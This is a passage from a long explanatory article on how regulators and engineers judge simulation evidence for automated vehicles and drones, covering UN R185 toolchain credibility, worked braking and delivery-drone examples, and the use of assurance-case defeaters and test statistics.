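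A manufacturer can't measure these properties directly, so it documents the work that produces them. Management comes first, because developers change simulators constantly. The manufacturer has to keep every simulator version that produced evidence for the approval and be able to trace each result to its version. If engineers replace the tyre model halfway through a test campaign, an assessor can find out which simulated stops used the old one.

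The manufacturer also has to show that its organisation and the individuals on its team are competent. Their competence matters most when mistakes produce plausible results. For example, an engineer who has never measured tyre grip may not notice anything wrong when a simulated car stops as quickly on a wet road as on a dry one.

Data pedigree is the record of where the simulator's data came from, what conditions they cover and how precise they are. A friction value might come from the test track, a tyre supplier or a textbook. The record also shows which data the engineers used to tune the model. If they adjusted the friction until the simulator matched ten track runs, those runs can't also serve as evidence that the simulator is accurate.

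In verification, the team looks for errors in the calculation itself. One source is the length of the time step. A car at 60 km/h moves 17 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, so a simulator that updates at that interval can misplace the start of braking by almost that much. Engineers can shorten the step and see whether the result changes. They also vary each input in turn to see which ones matter. For a stop on a wet road, friction matters far more than air resistance.

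For validation, the manufacturer must document its metrics and acceptance thresholds. Its last task is to characterise the uncertainty by estimating how wrong each input and each part of the model might be, calculating the effect on the result, and adding a safety margin to match. The application for approval must include a simulation handbook, a summary of the credibility assessment and a statement of the uncertainty in the results.

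UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, also combines tests with a credibility assessment. Its contents list on EUR-Lex has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### Checking a braking model against a track

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use simulation to support its claim that its car can stop within 30 metres from 60 km/h on dry and wet asphalt. The engineers choose the distance from the brake command to standstill as their metric. They set the tolerance at 5%, so the simulated distance must be within 5% of the average measured on the track.

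Their simulator uses a brake response time of 0.3 seconds, with a μ of 0.8 on dry asphalt and 0.6 on wet. The values come from earlier measurements, so the new track runs are an independent check. The team makes ten stops in each of four conditions, with these invented results:

| Condition | Simulated distance | Track average | Difference | Standard deviation on track | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
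| Dry, 60 km/h | 22.7 m | 23.1 m | 0.4 m (1.7%) | 0.5 m | Yes |
| Wet, 40 km/h | 13.8 m | 14.2 m | 0.4 m (2.8%) | 0.5 m | Yes |
| Wet, 60 km/h | 28.6 m | 29.6 m | 1.0 m (3.4%) | 0.9 m | Yes |
| Wet, 80 km/h | 48.6 m | 53.8 m | 5.2 m (9.7%) | 1.6 m | No |

The simulator fails at 80 km/h because it uses the same grip at every speed. A real tyre loses grip on a wet road as speed rises, because it has less time to push the water aside. The team can either improve the tyre model and test it again, or exclude wet roads above 60 km/h from the toolchain's scope.

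At 60 km/h on the wet track, the simulator is within tolerance and the simulated car stops with 1.4 metres to spare. The team still has to add a margin for uncertainty. If the track distances follow a normal distribution, the margin that covers the next real stop with 95% probability is

d + t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where d is the average difference between track and simulation, s is the standard deviation on the track, n is the number of runs and t is 1.83 for ten runs. This gives 1.0 + 1.83 × 0.9 × 1.05, or 2.7 metres. With the margin, the stopping distance is 31.3 metres, and the simulated pass no longer supports the claim. On the dry track the margin is 1.4 metres, so the distance rises to 24.1 metres and the pass stands.

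The manufacturer could make the car slow down to 55 km/h in rain. The simulated distance on the wet road is then 24.4 metres. Adding the full 2.7-metre margin calculated at 60 km/h gives 27.1 metres, which is well within the limit.

A 5% chance of a longer stop may still be too high for a safety claim. The margin at 60 km/h on the wet track must increase to 4.6 metres to cover 99 of every 100 stops with 95% confidence. Ten runs with one car on one track also don't include all the variation on real roads. For example, if a wet road has a μ of 0.55 instead of 0.6, the simulated stopping distance from 60 km/h increases by another 2.1 metres.

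The results therefore support using the simulator only for straight-line stops by this type of car, with tyres and brakes in similar condition to those tested on the track. They cover dry roads at about 60 km/h, and wet roads at 40 to 60 km/h if the grip and water depth are similar to the track's. The team needs new physical tests for ice, worn tyres or overheated brakes.

### ISO's specification for toolchains

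ISO/PAS 34506:2026 gives manufacturers a common way to assess a whole toolchain. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) can publish sooner than a full standard. It covers credibility on three levels: the toolchain's performance, how developers built it, and how people use it.

A toolchain can be satisfactory on one level and fail on another. The braking simulator above performs well on wet roads at 40 km/h, but that does not support using its results at 100 km/h. A careful development process also does not guarantee accurate results.

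The specification excludes the credibility of individual simulation models, such as the tyre model or a lidar model, so a manufacturer that follows it still needs another method to assess each one. Some methods exist for vehicle motion, such as ISO 19365, which describes how to compare a simulated stability-control test with a physical one. Models of sensors in bad weather are harder to assess, for the reasons given in the fourth section.

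The whole toolchain still needs to be checked after the individual models have been. A camera model and a braking model may each be accurate, but if the connection between them delays every image by a tenth of a second, the simulated car will brake 1.7 metres later at 60 km/h. That error is larger than the braking model's average error at the same speed on the wet track.

### Who sets the tolerances?

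The main weakness of these rules is that the manufacturer chooses both the tolerance and the scenarios for validating its simulator. A 10% tolerance would have let the braking simulator pass in all four conditions, and without wet runs nobody would have discovered the problem at 80 km/h. Even 5% was too loose for the claim about stopping within 30 metres, because 5% of 30 metres is 1.5 metres and the simulated car stopped only 1.4 metres short of that limit. A sensible tolerance depends on how close the vehicle comes to failing, so an assessor has to check the tolerance against each claim.

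The authority can reject a poor choice, but it relies mainly on the manufacturer's documents. Under Part 4, the authority may run physical tests of the simulator but does not have to. The mandatory tests in Part 3 check the vehicle, and would reveal an error in the simulator only if someone simulated the same tests and compared the results.

Mutual recognition adds to the problem because a manufacturer needs approval from only one authority to sell in all the countries that apply R185, so the least demanding assessor can determine how good a simulator has to be. Common guidance should reduce the differences between assessors, but the drafting is unfinished. In a September 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain identified requirements in R185 with no matching assessment provisions. The European Commission has also listed further work on credibility and testing, and a new working group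 has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

*ADS* (2026), from the engineering standards body SAE, proposes letting an authority point out scenarios missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. This would address the choice of scenarios but not the choice of tolerance, and the authority and the manufacturer would have to agree on the protocols.

Supporters of flexible rules reply that fixed tests are easy to tune for. Volkswagen, for example, programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Developers of automated vehicles could tune for a test without cheating. If every approval used the same pedestrian, crossing at the same speed on the same track, engineers would naturally practise that scenario until the vehicle passed, and regulators would learn little about how it responds to other pedestrians. Similarly, a team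 could calibrate its simulator on the official validation runs. AAMVA, which represents the officials who register vehicles and license drivers in the United States and Canada, also supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones in its comments on the GTR, AAMVA (2026).

This is a good argument against publishing a fixed list of scenarios, but a much weaker one for letting the manufacturer choose them. An authority could pick several conditions within the toolchain's declared scope, ask the manufacturer to submit its simulated results, and only then run the track tests, so that nobody could tune the simulator to those runs in advance.

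Such a check can be useful even if it is small, because a simulator with a serious fault on wet roads would probably fail the first time the authority chose a wet road. But a small check can't prove much. If the authority chose ten conditions at random and all ten results fell within the tolerance, up to 26% of the other conditions might still fall outside it, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 conditions.

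### Other countries

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the safety regulator NHTSA buys some afterwards to check them. The federal standards include physical tests, such as one that requires a car with cold brakes to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. But no federal safety rule covers automated driving, according to Inside Global Tech, so a manufacturer doesn't have to give the federal government track results for its driving software before selling the vehicle.

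The GTR could change this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start the process of adopting all or part of a new GTR, or explain in writing why it can't. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and advanced verification and validation methods. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027.

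According to UNECE records, China's representative said in January 2026 that the country's national regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. The regulation therefore starts from the same combination of virtual, track and real-world evidence. China also has separate recommended standards for testing automated driving on tracks and on public roads, published in 2022 and 2024.

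Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally before authorising it. The government's safety principles must aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The Act does not list any track tests, so the physical evidence required depends on the regulations made under it and on the vehicle's type approval.

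### What civil aviation does differently

Aviation authorities set more of the numerical limits themselves. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) qualifies a flight simulator for training airline pilots, it compares the simulator with measurements from the real aircraft, using tolerances written into its rules. For a stop on a dry runway with wheel brakes alone, the simulated stopping time must be within 5% of the real one. If the aircraft needs up to 4,000 feet (1,220 metres) to stop, the simulated distance must be within 10% or 200 feet, whichever is smaller. FAA inspectors evaluate the simulator before it enters service and at regular intervals afterwards.

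These flight simulators are used to train pilots, not to certify aircraft, and a 10% error that hardly affects training could invalidate a safety claim. The FAA also deals with a few types of simulator and well-understood physics, whereas an automated car's simulator has to represent cameras, traffic and pedestrians. Still, the FAA's practice shows that a regulator can set a tolerance for each kind of result and check the simulator's results against physical tests.

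For the aircraft itself, US rules on wet runways combine calculation with physical tests, an approach that would also suit the braking example. The manufacturer may calculate how far a large aeroplane needs to stop after abandoning a take-off, but it must use a prescribed formula for the runway's grip and demonstrate the anti-skid system in tests on a smooth, wet runway. Unless it measures the system's efficiency in those tests, it must use a default of 30%, 50% or 80%, depending on the type of system, so it needs physical evidence to get credit for better brakes.

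For some drones, the FAA relies on flight testing even more heavily. To certify the Matternet M2 delivery drone in 2022, it required the applicant to complete a programme of test flights without losing control of the drone, letting it leave its permitted area or making an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. Like a clean mileage record, this evidence is limited by the hours flown and the conditions they included.

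## How does an assurance case record a doubt that simulation cannot remove?

An assurance case can record such a doubt as a defeater, which links the doubt to the safety claim it could undermine. The defeater stays open until the team answers it with evidence or someone accepts the remaining risk. The rules in the previous section require manufacturers to document their simulators' limitations, but a list of limitations doesn't show which safety claims they affect.

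### A delivery drone with 100,000 simulated flights

Suppose a company wants to deliver parcels by drone. The drone's operational design domain (ODD) consists of suburban routes of up to 10 km, flown below 120 metres by day and night, in winds of up to 10 metres a second and visibility down to 100 metres. The drone carries a satellite receiver, inertial sensors, a camera and a lidar. The top claim of its assurance case is that it navigates safely throughout its ODD. Four narrower claims support this one:

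- Planning: the software chooses a safe path whenever its sensor data are correct.
- Obstacles: the sensors detect obstacles early enough in any visibility the ODD allows.
- Position: the drone knows where it is to within two metres throughout its service life.
- Signal loss: the drone lands safely if interference disrupts its satellite navigation.

The evidence for all four is 100,000 simulated flights in which the drone never hit anything, left its route or landed outside a permitted site. The zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that the simulated drone fails in fewer than about one flight in 33,000. Whether this holds for the real drone depends on how accurate the simulator is.

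### Three ways to doubt a simulated test

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) distinguishes three kinds of defeater, using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as the discovery that Tweety is a penguin. An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence, since Tweety may be a bat. An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but gives a condition under which the conclusion does not follow. For example, Tweety may be a bird that is still too young to fly.

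For the delivery drone, a rebutting defeater would be a trial flight in which a real drone hits a mast in weather within its ODD. That would make the claim false regardless of the simulation results. An undermining defeater would be the discovery that the simulator lets drones pass through walls, as the cave simulator in the section on weather did. Some of the 100,000 successes might then be collisions that nobody counted. An undercutting defeater would be the discovery that the simulated lidar has a longer range in fog than the real one. The simulated drone completed every flight, but that doesn't show that a real one would avoid the mast.

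The reality gap usually undermines the evidence or undercuts the inference drawn from it. A difference between the simulator and the world is a reason to distrust a result, but it does not prove that the drone is unsafe. Which it does often depends on how the team words its evidence. If the evidence reads "the drone avoids obstacles in fog", an unrealistic fog model undermines it. If it reads "the drone avoided obstacles in 20,000 flights with simulated fog", the statement is true, but the fog model undercuts the inference from those flights to the real drone.

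The second wording is better because it shows that step. In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) similarly recommend that developers state what they measured separately from what they infer from it.

Only an actual failure can rebut a claim, and a failure in simulation may be a false alarm. If a real drone fails, the company can fix the drone, restrict the claim (by removing fog from the operational design domain, for example), show that the failure report was mistaken, or accept lower confidence. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists these options for any evidence that contradicts a claim.

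### Why more simulated flights leave the doubt in place

Bloomfield and colleagues also describe a way to judge whether evidence supports a claim at all. It compares how likely the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how likely it would be if C were false:

log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)]

A large positive value means the evidence supports the claim, a value near zero means the evidence has little bearing on it, and a strongly negative value means the evidence counts against it.

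Suppose a drone that is safe in real fog has a 99% chance of passing all the simulated fog flights. A drone that is unsafe in real fog has a 95% chance, because the simulator leaves out the effect that makes it unsafe. With base-10 logarithms, passing gives a measure of about 0.02. Now suppose the company flies a set of tests in real fog that a safe drone has a 99% chance of passing and an unsafe one has only a 10% chance of passing. Passing these tests gives a measure of about 1.

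These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and colleagues do not require numbers. The comparison still shows why simulation cannot remove some doubts. Another 100,000 simulated flights with the same fog model would barely lower the 95%, since a drone that passes because the simulator omits something will keep passing.

### How Assurance 2.0 treats a doubt

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced a method for building and checking assurance cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Each claim in such a case is true, false or unsupported. A claim that rests on several others is true only if all of them are true, and otherwise it is unsupported. An open defeater makes the claim it affects unsupported, along with every claim that rests on it, even if nobody has investigated the doubt yet. One open doubt about fog therefore leaves the drone's obstacle claim unsupported. The claim that the drone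 navigates safely throughout its ODD is then unsupported too, even if the other three claims it rests on are true.

If all four claims are true, so is the top claim that the drone navigates safely. If one of them fails, the top claim becomes unsupported but not necessarily false, since the drone might never meet dense fog on its routes.

The team answers a defeater by building a smaller argument beneath it. If this argument sustains the doubt, the team has to change the drone, the claim or the reasoning. If it refutes the doubt, the claims above return to the status they would have had without it. One way to refute a defeater is to attach a second defeater to it. Suppose the doubt is that real fog reflects more laser light back to the sensor than simulated fog does, and so creates false obstacles. Measurements showing that the real lidar filters out this light would refute the doubt. Asserting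 that the fog model is accurate would not, because that is the point in dispute.

The team can also accept a justified doubt as a residual risk if it explains in writing why the likelihood and the harm are tolerable. The method then treats the defeater as false, as if the team had refuted it, and the top claim can become true again. An open defeater and a residual doubt may therefore concern the same fault in the simulator, but someone has taken responsibility for the residual doubt. An assessor who looks only at the top claim can't tell whether the company measured its lidar in fog or accepted the risk without measuring it, so the written justification needs as much scrutiny as a test report.

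Sources use the term "residual doubt" differently. Goodenough and colleagues use it for any unanswered defeater, whether or not anyone has accepted it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses it in the Assurance 2.0 sense and lists where such doubts come from: gaps in the logic, weak evidence, and reasoning that is valid in form but unsound in the context of use. It adds contextual doubt, which comes from surroundings the developer can't control. Fog and jamming can both cause contextual doubt, and monitoring the system in operation is one way to manage it.

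An Assurance 2.0 case is finished only when the team has refuted or accepted every defeater. The delivery drone's case is therefore unfinished while the doubt about fog stays open.

### Cases built entirely from doubts

Assurance 2.0 normally starts with reasons to believe a claim and uses defeaters to test them, whereas eliminative argumentation starts with reasons to disbelieve it. Goodenough and colleagues based eliminative argumentation on the philosopher Francis Bacon's idea that a claim deserves confidence only to the extent that someone has eliminated the reasons for doubting it. A successful test therefore has no value until the team identifies the doubt it removes.

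The 100,000 flights therefore help to eliminate the doubt about whether the planning software avoids obstacles that the sensors have reported correctly, but no number of them would reduce the doubt about real fog.

Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. In their example, a team claims that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The team has eliminated four of six doubts, so its confidence is "4 out of 6". The remaining doubts are whether the people who tried the keypad were typical and whether they used it in typical conditions. The score is not a probability of two-thirds, because some doubts matter more than others and nobody knows how many are missing from the list.

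The approaches also differ on whether answering a doubt increases confidence. In the logic of Assurance 2.0, a refuted defeater leaves the case as if nobody had raised it, although the 2020 manifesto also ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that a team has dealt with. In eliminative argumentation, each answer increases confidence. This seems right when the team searched hard for a failure and found none, but then the search justifies the added confidence, and the number of answered doubts doesn't show how thorough the search was.

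With either approach, the list of doubts may be incomplete. The company could refute every reason it has thought of for the drone to be unsafe, and the drone could still fail for another reason. Goodenough and colleagues record this possibility as a separate undercutting defeater.

### What a Defeater Card records

In many assurance cases a defeater is a single sentence, and some published ones amount to "unless it doesn't work". *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form instead. It draws 16 criteria for good documentation from 46 papers and arranges the form around six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how.

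One of their example cards concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. Its detect-and-avoid system combines radar, a camera and position broadcasts from other aircraft so that the drone can avoid them. The table shows the card's fields.

| Field | What it records | Entry for the detect-and-avoid system |
|---|---|---|
| ID, tag, version, date | How to find and trace the doubt | BVLOS-DF-01, sensor fusion confidence, 1.0, March 2025 |
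| Type | The category of doubt | Evidence validity |
| Status | Whether the doubt is open, mitigated or residual | Open |
| What: affected node | The claim or evidence in doubt | The system reliably identifies and classifies all nearby airborne hazards |
| What: description | What could be wrong | When the sensors disagree, the system switches between avoiding an object and ignoring it |
| What: source | How someone found the doubt | Simulated trials, then flight data from Arizona in 2024 |
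| Why: rationale | Why the doubt matters | Combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors |
| Why: assumptions | The premises of the analysis | Sensor noise follows the same pattern everywhere |
| Why: severity | How serious the doubt is | Moderate to high, with late evasive manoeuvres in two of eight test flights |
| Who: automated | Tools that contributed | None |
| Who: human | Contributors' expertise | Safety assurance, machine perception, flight regulations |
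| When: trigger | What brings the problem on | Glare near the horizon or partial cloud |
| When: frequency | How often it occurs | In 15% of 100 test missions |
| When: phase | The stage at which it matters | Operational testing |
| Where: component | The part affected | The software that merges sensor data and rates its own confidence |
| Where: context | The operating conditions | Daytime flights in mixed visibility |
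| How: monitoring and mitigation | What the team does about it | Keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun |
| How: reliability and validity | Why the measure should work | Stable results over 50 flights in changing light |
| How: limitations | Where the measure falls short | Not available on all airframes |
| How: residual risks | What remains afterwards | Missed aircraft, and several sensors degrading together |
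| Comments | Anything else | None |

The numbers on this card seem to be illustrative rather than flight data, although Gohar and colleagues do not say which. The card cites real flights, but the paper describes only a literature review and two worked examples, with no flight campaign. The figures also don't fit together well. The problem appears in 15% of 100 missions in one field and in two of eight flights in another. The card also treats delays of more than 1.5 seconds as breaking a two-second limit, but a 1.6-second delay would be within that limit. These problems make the 15% unsuitable to quote as a measured failure rate for detect-and-avoid systems.

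The status on the card does not follow directly from the other fields. The doubt remains open although the card lists a mitigation, which deals with glare but not with the radar clutter that is also in the full description. "Mitigated" means the team has acted against a real problem, and some risk may remain. None of the three example labels fits a doubt that turned out to be wrong, which Assurance 2.0 would treat as refuted.

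The card has no separate field for re-evaluation triggers, the events that should make a team look at a doubt again. One of the 16 criteria calls for them, and they belong under "how", next to monitoring. They are easy to confuse with the trigger under "when", which is the condition that causes the failure. For example, glare belongs under "when" because it may cause the drone to miss an aircraft, while a change of camera is a re-evaluation trigger because engineers should then reconsider the whole card. The detect-and-avoid card has no re-evaluation trigger, and without one a doubt can easily stay closed after the hardware used to settle it is no longer in use.

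### Three open defeaters for the delivery drone

The delivery company could record its three most important doubts as follows. Each entry shows only the most relevant fields, and every status is "open".

| | Fog | Calibration drift | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected claim | Obstacles: the sensors detect obstacles early enough in any visibility the ODD allows | Position: the drone knows where it is to within two metres throughout its service life | Signal loss: the drone lands safely if interference disrupts its satellite navigation |
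| Defeater | Unless real fog hides obstacles that simulated fog leaves visible | Unless the sensors shift or age more between inspections than the simulator assumes | Unless real interference affects the receiver in ways that the simulated kinds do not |
| Why simulation cannot answer it | Every run uses the same fog model, so more runs repeat its omissions | The rate of drift is an input to the simulator, and nobody has measured it | The simulator contains only the interference its makers thought of, and an opponent can choose another kind |
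| Physical evidence that would | Detection rates for known obstacles in natural fog of measured density | Calibration checks on drones after hundreds of hours of flight | Flights with the real receiver and antenna on an authorised range |
| Look again when | The lidar, its filter software or the visibility limit changes | The sensor mount, supplier or inspection interval changes | The receiver changes, or operators report a new kind of interference |

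All three defeaters undercut the argument. If any of them holds, the record of 100,000 successful flights is still accurate but does not establish the claim. The planning claim has no open defeater and can remain true, while the other three claims and the top claim are unsupported.

The evidence in the jamming column would resolve only part of the doubt, because a range test can't show what an opponent will try next. The company would do better to split this defeater in two, one about the hardware and one about future tactics, so that a successful range test closes only the first.

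### Searching for doubts

The three doubts above were easy to choose because earlier sections had described the physics. A team with a new system needs some way to search. In 2025, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, sorted published defeaters into seven categories, most of which they illustrate with small drones:

- Logical fallacies: the drone has a good signal on the ground, so it will have one in the air.
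- Contextual: stronger wind than expected drains the battery.
- Evidence validity: the tests that set the wind limit did not include turbulence.
- Requirements: nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system.
- Structural: the transmitter has no backup.
- Adversarial: someone deliberately jams the link.
- Uncertainty: random turbulence, spurious data or an unforeseen phenomenon defeats obstacle detection.

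The taxonomy rests on only six safety arguments from ten papers, including some of the team's own, because companies publish few assurance cases. The categories also overlap. The doubt about fog is contextual because it concerns the weather, but it also concerns the validity of the simulated evidence. The list is therefore more useful for finding doubts than for classifying them. For example, an engineer who sees nothing recorded under "adversarial" has a reason to think about jamming.

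Language models can produce candidate doubts much faster. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two assurance cases, one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider and one for a drone's battery. They then compared the doubts it produced with 123 defeaters from human analysts. The model fully matched more than half of them, partly matched more than a third and missed fewer than 15%. When asked for further doubts about the drone, it added five plausible ones, including the risk that the drone would use extra power to dodge attacking birds. It also produced far-fetched ones, such as budget constraints.

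The model was weakest at identifying unstated assumptions. An analyst had questioned whether the collider's protection system was monitoring the right signal, but the model's analysis assumed that it was. This is a serious weakness for finding reality gaps, because when a simulator leaves out an effect, every claim that rests on the simulator usually assumes, without stating it, that the effect does not matter.

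Someone also has to separate the useful doubts from the rest. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, examined 172 defeaters that GPT-4 had written about the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control. Two reviewers had scored each defeater from 0 to 2 on how well it explained what was wrong, where and why. Their agreement was poor, with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance, never exceeding 0.442. It was slightly below zero for the reasons behind the cruise-control doubts.

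Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program mainly on defeaters that the reviewers had scored alike and tested it on those they had scored differently. Its average F1 score was 0.84, where 1 is the best possible, but this probably overstates how well it rates defeaters. When one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, a program that always gives a 2 will agree with one of them, and this program gave a 2 in 169 of 184 ratings. Its F1 scores against each reviewer separately were between 0.43 and 0.69.

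GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, and current models would probably find more of the known doubts. But experts disagree about what counts as a good doubt, and better models will not settle that disagreement. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), which tests language models as reviewers of assurance cases, also finds that human reviewers are still needed. With any model, answering doubts takes more work than generating them, since a model can write a hundred doubts about a simulator in a minute, while answering just one may take a winter of flights in real fog.

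### Are defeaters worth the effort?

One objection is that doubts never end. An assessor can question the fog tests, then the instrument that measured the fog, then the laboratory that calibrated the instrument. Goodenough and colleagues concede this in principle, but in practice they stop when a claim is so obvious that further argument would not increase confidence, and they mark that point. Every safety decision involves stopping somewhere, and a written record of where makes it easier for a reviewer to challenge.

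This reply justifies recording doubts, but it doesn't provide a rule for when to stop looking for them. For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Twelve had used defeaters, and a common difficulty was knowing when to stop looking for more. Established methods of failure analysis, by contrast, have criteria for when the analysis is complete. A team can set a minimum, such as considering every condition in the ODD for every sensor, but that leaves out conditions that nobody has listed.

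Another objection is that a team can add trivial defeaters for show, which Gohar and colleagues call "defeater hacking". Suppose the drone's case has seven defeaters and the company has answered four. It adds 50 easy ones and answers them all, which raises its score from 4 out of 7 to 54 out of 57. Some of the people Diemert and colleagues interviewed had noticed that a team can create such defeaters just by rewording claims, for example by turning "the battery has enough charge" into "unless the battery lacks charge".

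Counting the doubts that remain is a partial defence against padding. Goodenough and colleagues focus on the unanswered doubts rather than the total, and the drone still has three. A card's severity and rationale fields also make padding easier to recognise. But no form can stop a company that wants to mislead from leaving out the doubt about fog. Gohar and colleagues accept that this risk remains and suggest third-party assessment. An outside assessor who can add defeaters, and whose approval is required to close them, offers much better protection than a longer form.

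The hardest objection to answer is that defeaters may not improve decisions. Only six of the 19 practitioners had used the results of any confidence assessment, with or without defeaters, to help decide whether to deploy a system. The evidence in favour of defeaters is mostly testimony. One practitioner's organisation first looked for doubts after it had written safety cases for several releases of its product, and it found about 25 new problems, roughly 12 of which were hard to fix. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical products, used the eliminative method for a certification in 2018. It judged that the method made the assurance case more honest, although its earlier cases, written without the method, had also satisfied the auditors.

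These accounts suggest that defeaters help developers find faults, which is a benefit even if the final decision stays the same. The accounts don't show how often defeaters help. Diemert and colleagues recruited through their own professional networks, and people who found the method useless have little reason to write about it. A fairer test would give several teams the same assurance case with planted flaws, ask half of them to search for defeaters and the others to review it as usual, and compare how many flaws the two groups find and how often they approve the system.

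The argument for recording defeaters is stronger when the doubts are about simulators, because the defeaters affect how a company spends its test budget. Without them, the delivery company might run another 100,000 simulated flights and report twice as much evidence. With the three defeaters on record, an assessor can see that the new flights would close none of them.

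## What closes an open defeater, and may the system operate before then?

A developer can deal with an open defeater by answering it with physical evidence, changing the design, narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) so that the doubt no longer applies, or having a named person accept the remaining risk. Authorities let some vehicles operate before every doubt is settled and rely on monitoring to catch what the tests missed. Two Waymo recalls from the past year suggest that monitoring finds faults, but that the first repair may not fix them.

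### Four ways to deal with a doubt

Physical evidence answers a doubt directly. It must come from a test that the system could have failed, run in the conditions the doubt concerns. A team can misuse such a test by choosing easier conditions, repeating it until the system passes, or deciding what counts as a pass after seeing the results.

A design change removes the cause of the doubt. If the delivery drone's lidar can't detect a mast in fog, the company can add a radar. The radar raises new doubts, and the team still has to show that the change works on the real machine. Teams most often misuse this method by checking the change only in the simulator whose accuracy was in question.

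Narrowing the ODD is often the fastest option. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water and slowed down, but did not stop. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes that same day to restrict service at times and places where faster roads had a raised risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the recall in May.

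A narrower ODD protects people only if the operator can tell where the excluded condition will occur or the vehicle recognises it in time, which is harder than changing a map. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. A company can also abuse a narrower ODD by excluding a condition on paper and continuing to drive in it.

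Besides the written justification described in the previous section, accepting a doubt requires an owner with the authority to stop the service, and monitoring that would show if the risk was higher than expected. Acceptance is the easiest option to abuse because it needs no test, and the person who signs may have a sales target to meet. An assessor should be especially suspicious when a company accepts a doubt that it could have tested cheaply.

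A team with many doubts also has to decide where to start. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* proposes weighing how much a doubt affects the top claim and the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be justified, and how much effort it would take to resolve. For the delivery drone, this favours starting with calibration drift, because the company can measure it on flights it has to make anyway.

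### What makes a physical test sound

The team has to write down what counts as a failure before the first trial. It also has to decide how many trials to run. If reliability R is the share of all possible trials that the system would pass, n trials without a failure support R at 95% confidence when

Rⁿ ≤ 0.05

This is the exact form of the zero-failure formula from the second section. It gives 59 trials for a reliability of 95% and 299 for 99%. The table shows how many trials the team needs if its plan allows for failures.

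| Failures allowed | Trials for 95% reliability | Trials for 99% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |

One failure in 59 trials therefore supports a reliability of only about 92%. The team can't fix this by flying another 34 trials to reach the 93 in the table. Its plan allowed no failures, so the extra trials would give the drone a second chance, and a drone with a true reliability of 95% would then pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Discarding every failed series and starting again is worse, because the same drone has a 39% chance of producing at least one clean series of 59 in ten attempts.

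When engineers find the cause of a failure and fix it, they can fairly start a new series of tests, because they are testing a different drone. The record should still include the old series.

A biased choice of test conditions can be more misleading than a small number of trials. Suppose the drone fails in 20% of flights through patchy fog and never in even fog. If a quarter of foggy flights are through patchy fog, its overall failure rate in fog is 5%. The team could make a thousand flights in even fog without seeing a failure, while 14 flights in patchy fog would give it a better than 95% chance of seeing one.

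The trials must also be independent. Fifty-nine approaches to the same mast on one morning share the same drone, fog and sun angle, so they provide little more evidence than a few approaches would.

Even a sound test leaves some doubt, and the doubts add up. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applied Assurance 2.0's methods to a fragment of an argument with seven parts, and found that each part needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. The delivery drone's top claim rests on four others, so if the company is 95% confident in each, the doubt about the top claim could be as high as 20%.

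### The delivery drone's three doubts

The drone company's doubt about fog is that real fog may hide obstacles that simulated fog leaves visible. It could address this doubt with test flights, again using invented numbers. The drone flies at 15 metres a second, takes half a second to respond and slows at 5 m/s², so it needs 30 metres to stop. The company requires the drone to detect a thin mast from at least 40 metres away and counts any later detection as a failure. It plans 299 approaches in each of two visibility bands fixed in advance, 100 to 200 metres and 200 to 300 metres, and spreads them over many mornings and several drones.

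In the thicker fog, the drone detects the mast too late three times in the first 120 approaches, and the company stops the series. In the thinner fog it makes all 299 approaches without a failure. The company raises the minimum visibility in its ODD from 100 to 200 metres.

The limit then has to work in flight, because a drone can take off in clear air and meet a fog bank. The company launches only when instruments at both ends of the route show at least 400 metres of visibility, and it programs the drone to turn back when its sensors estimate visibility below 200 metres. In 59 flights towards real fog banks, the drone turns back every time, which supports a reliability of 95%.

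If one flight in 1,000 meets a fog bank that the instruments missed, up to one in 20,000 could carry on into it. The company uses this figure. It does not multiply it by the 2.5% of approaches on which the drone detected the mast too late, which would give one in 800,000, because the same lidar and camera both estimate the fog and look for the mast, so they may fail at both tasks together. The head of flight operations accepts the risk of one in 20,000 in writing.

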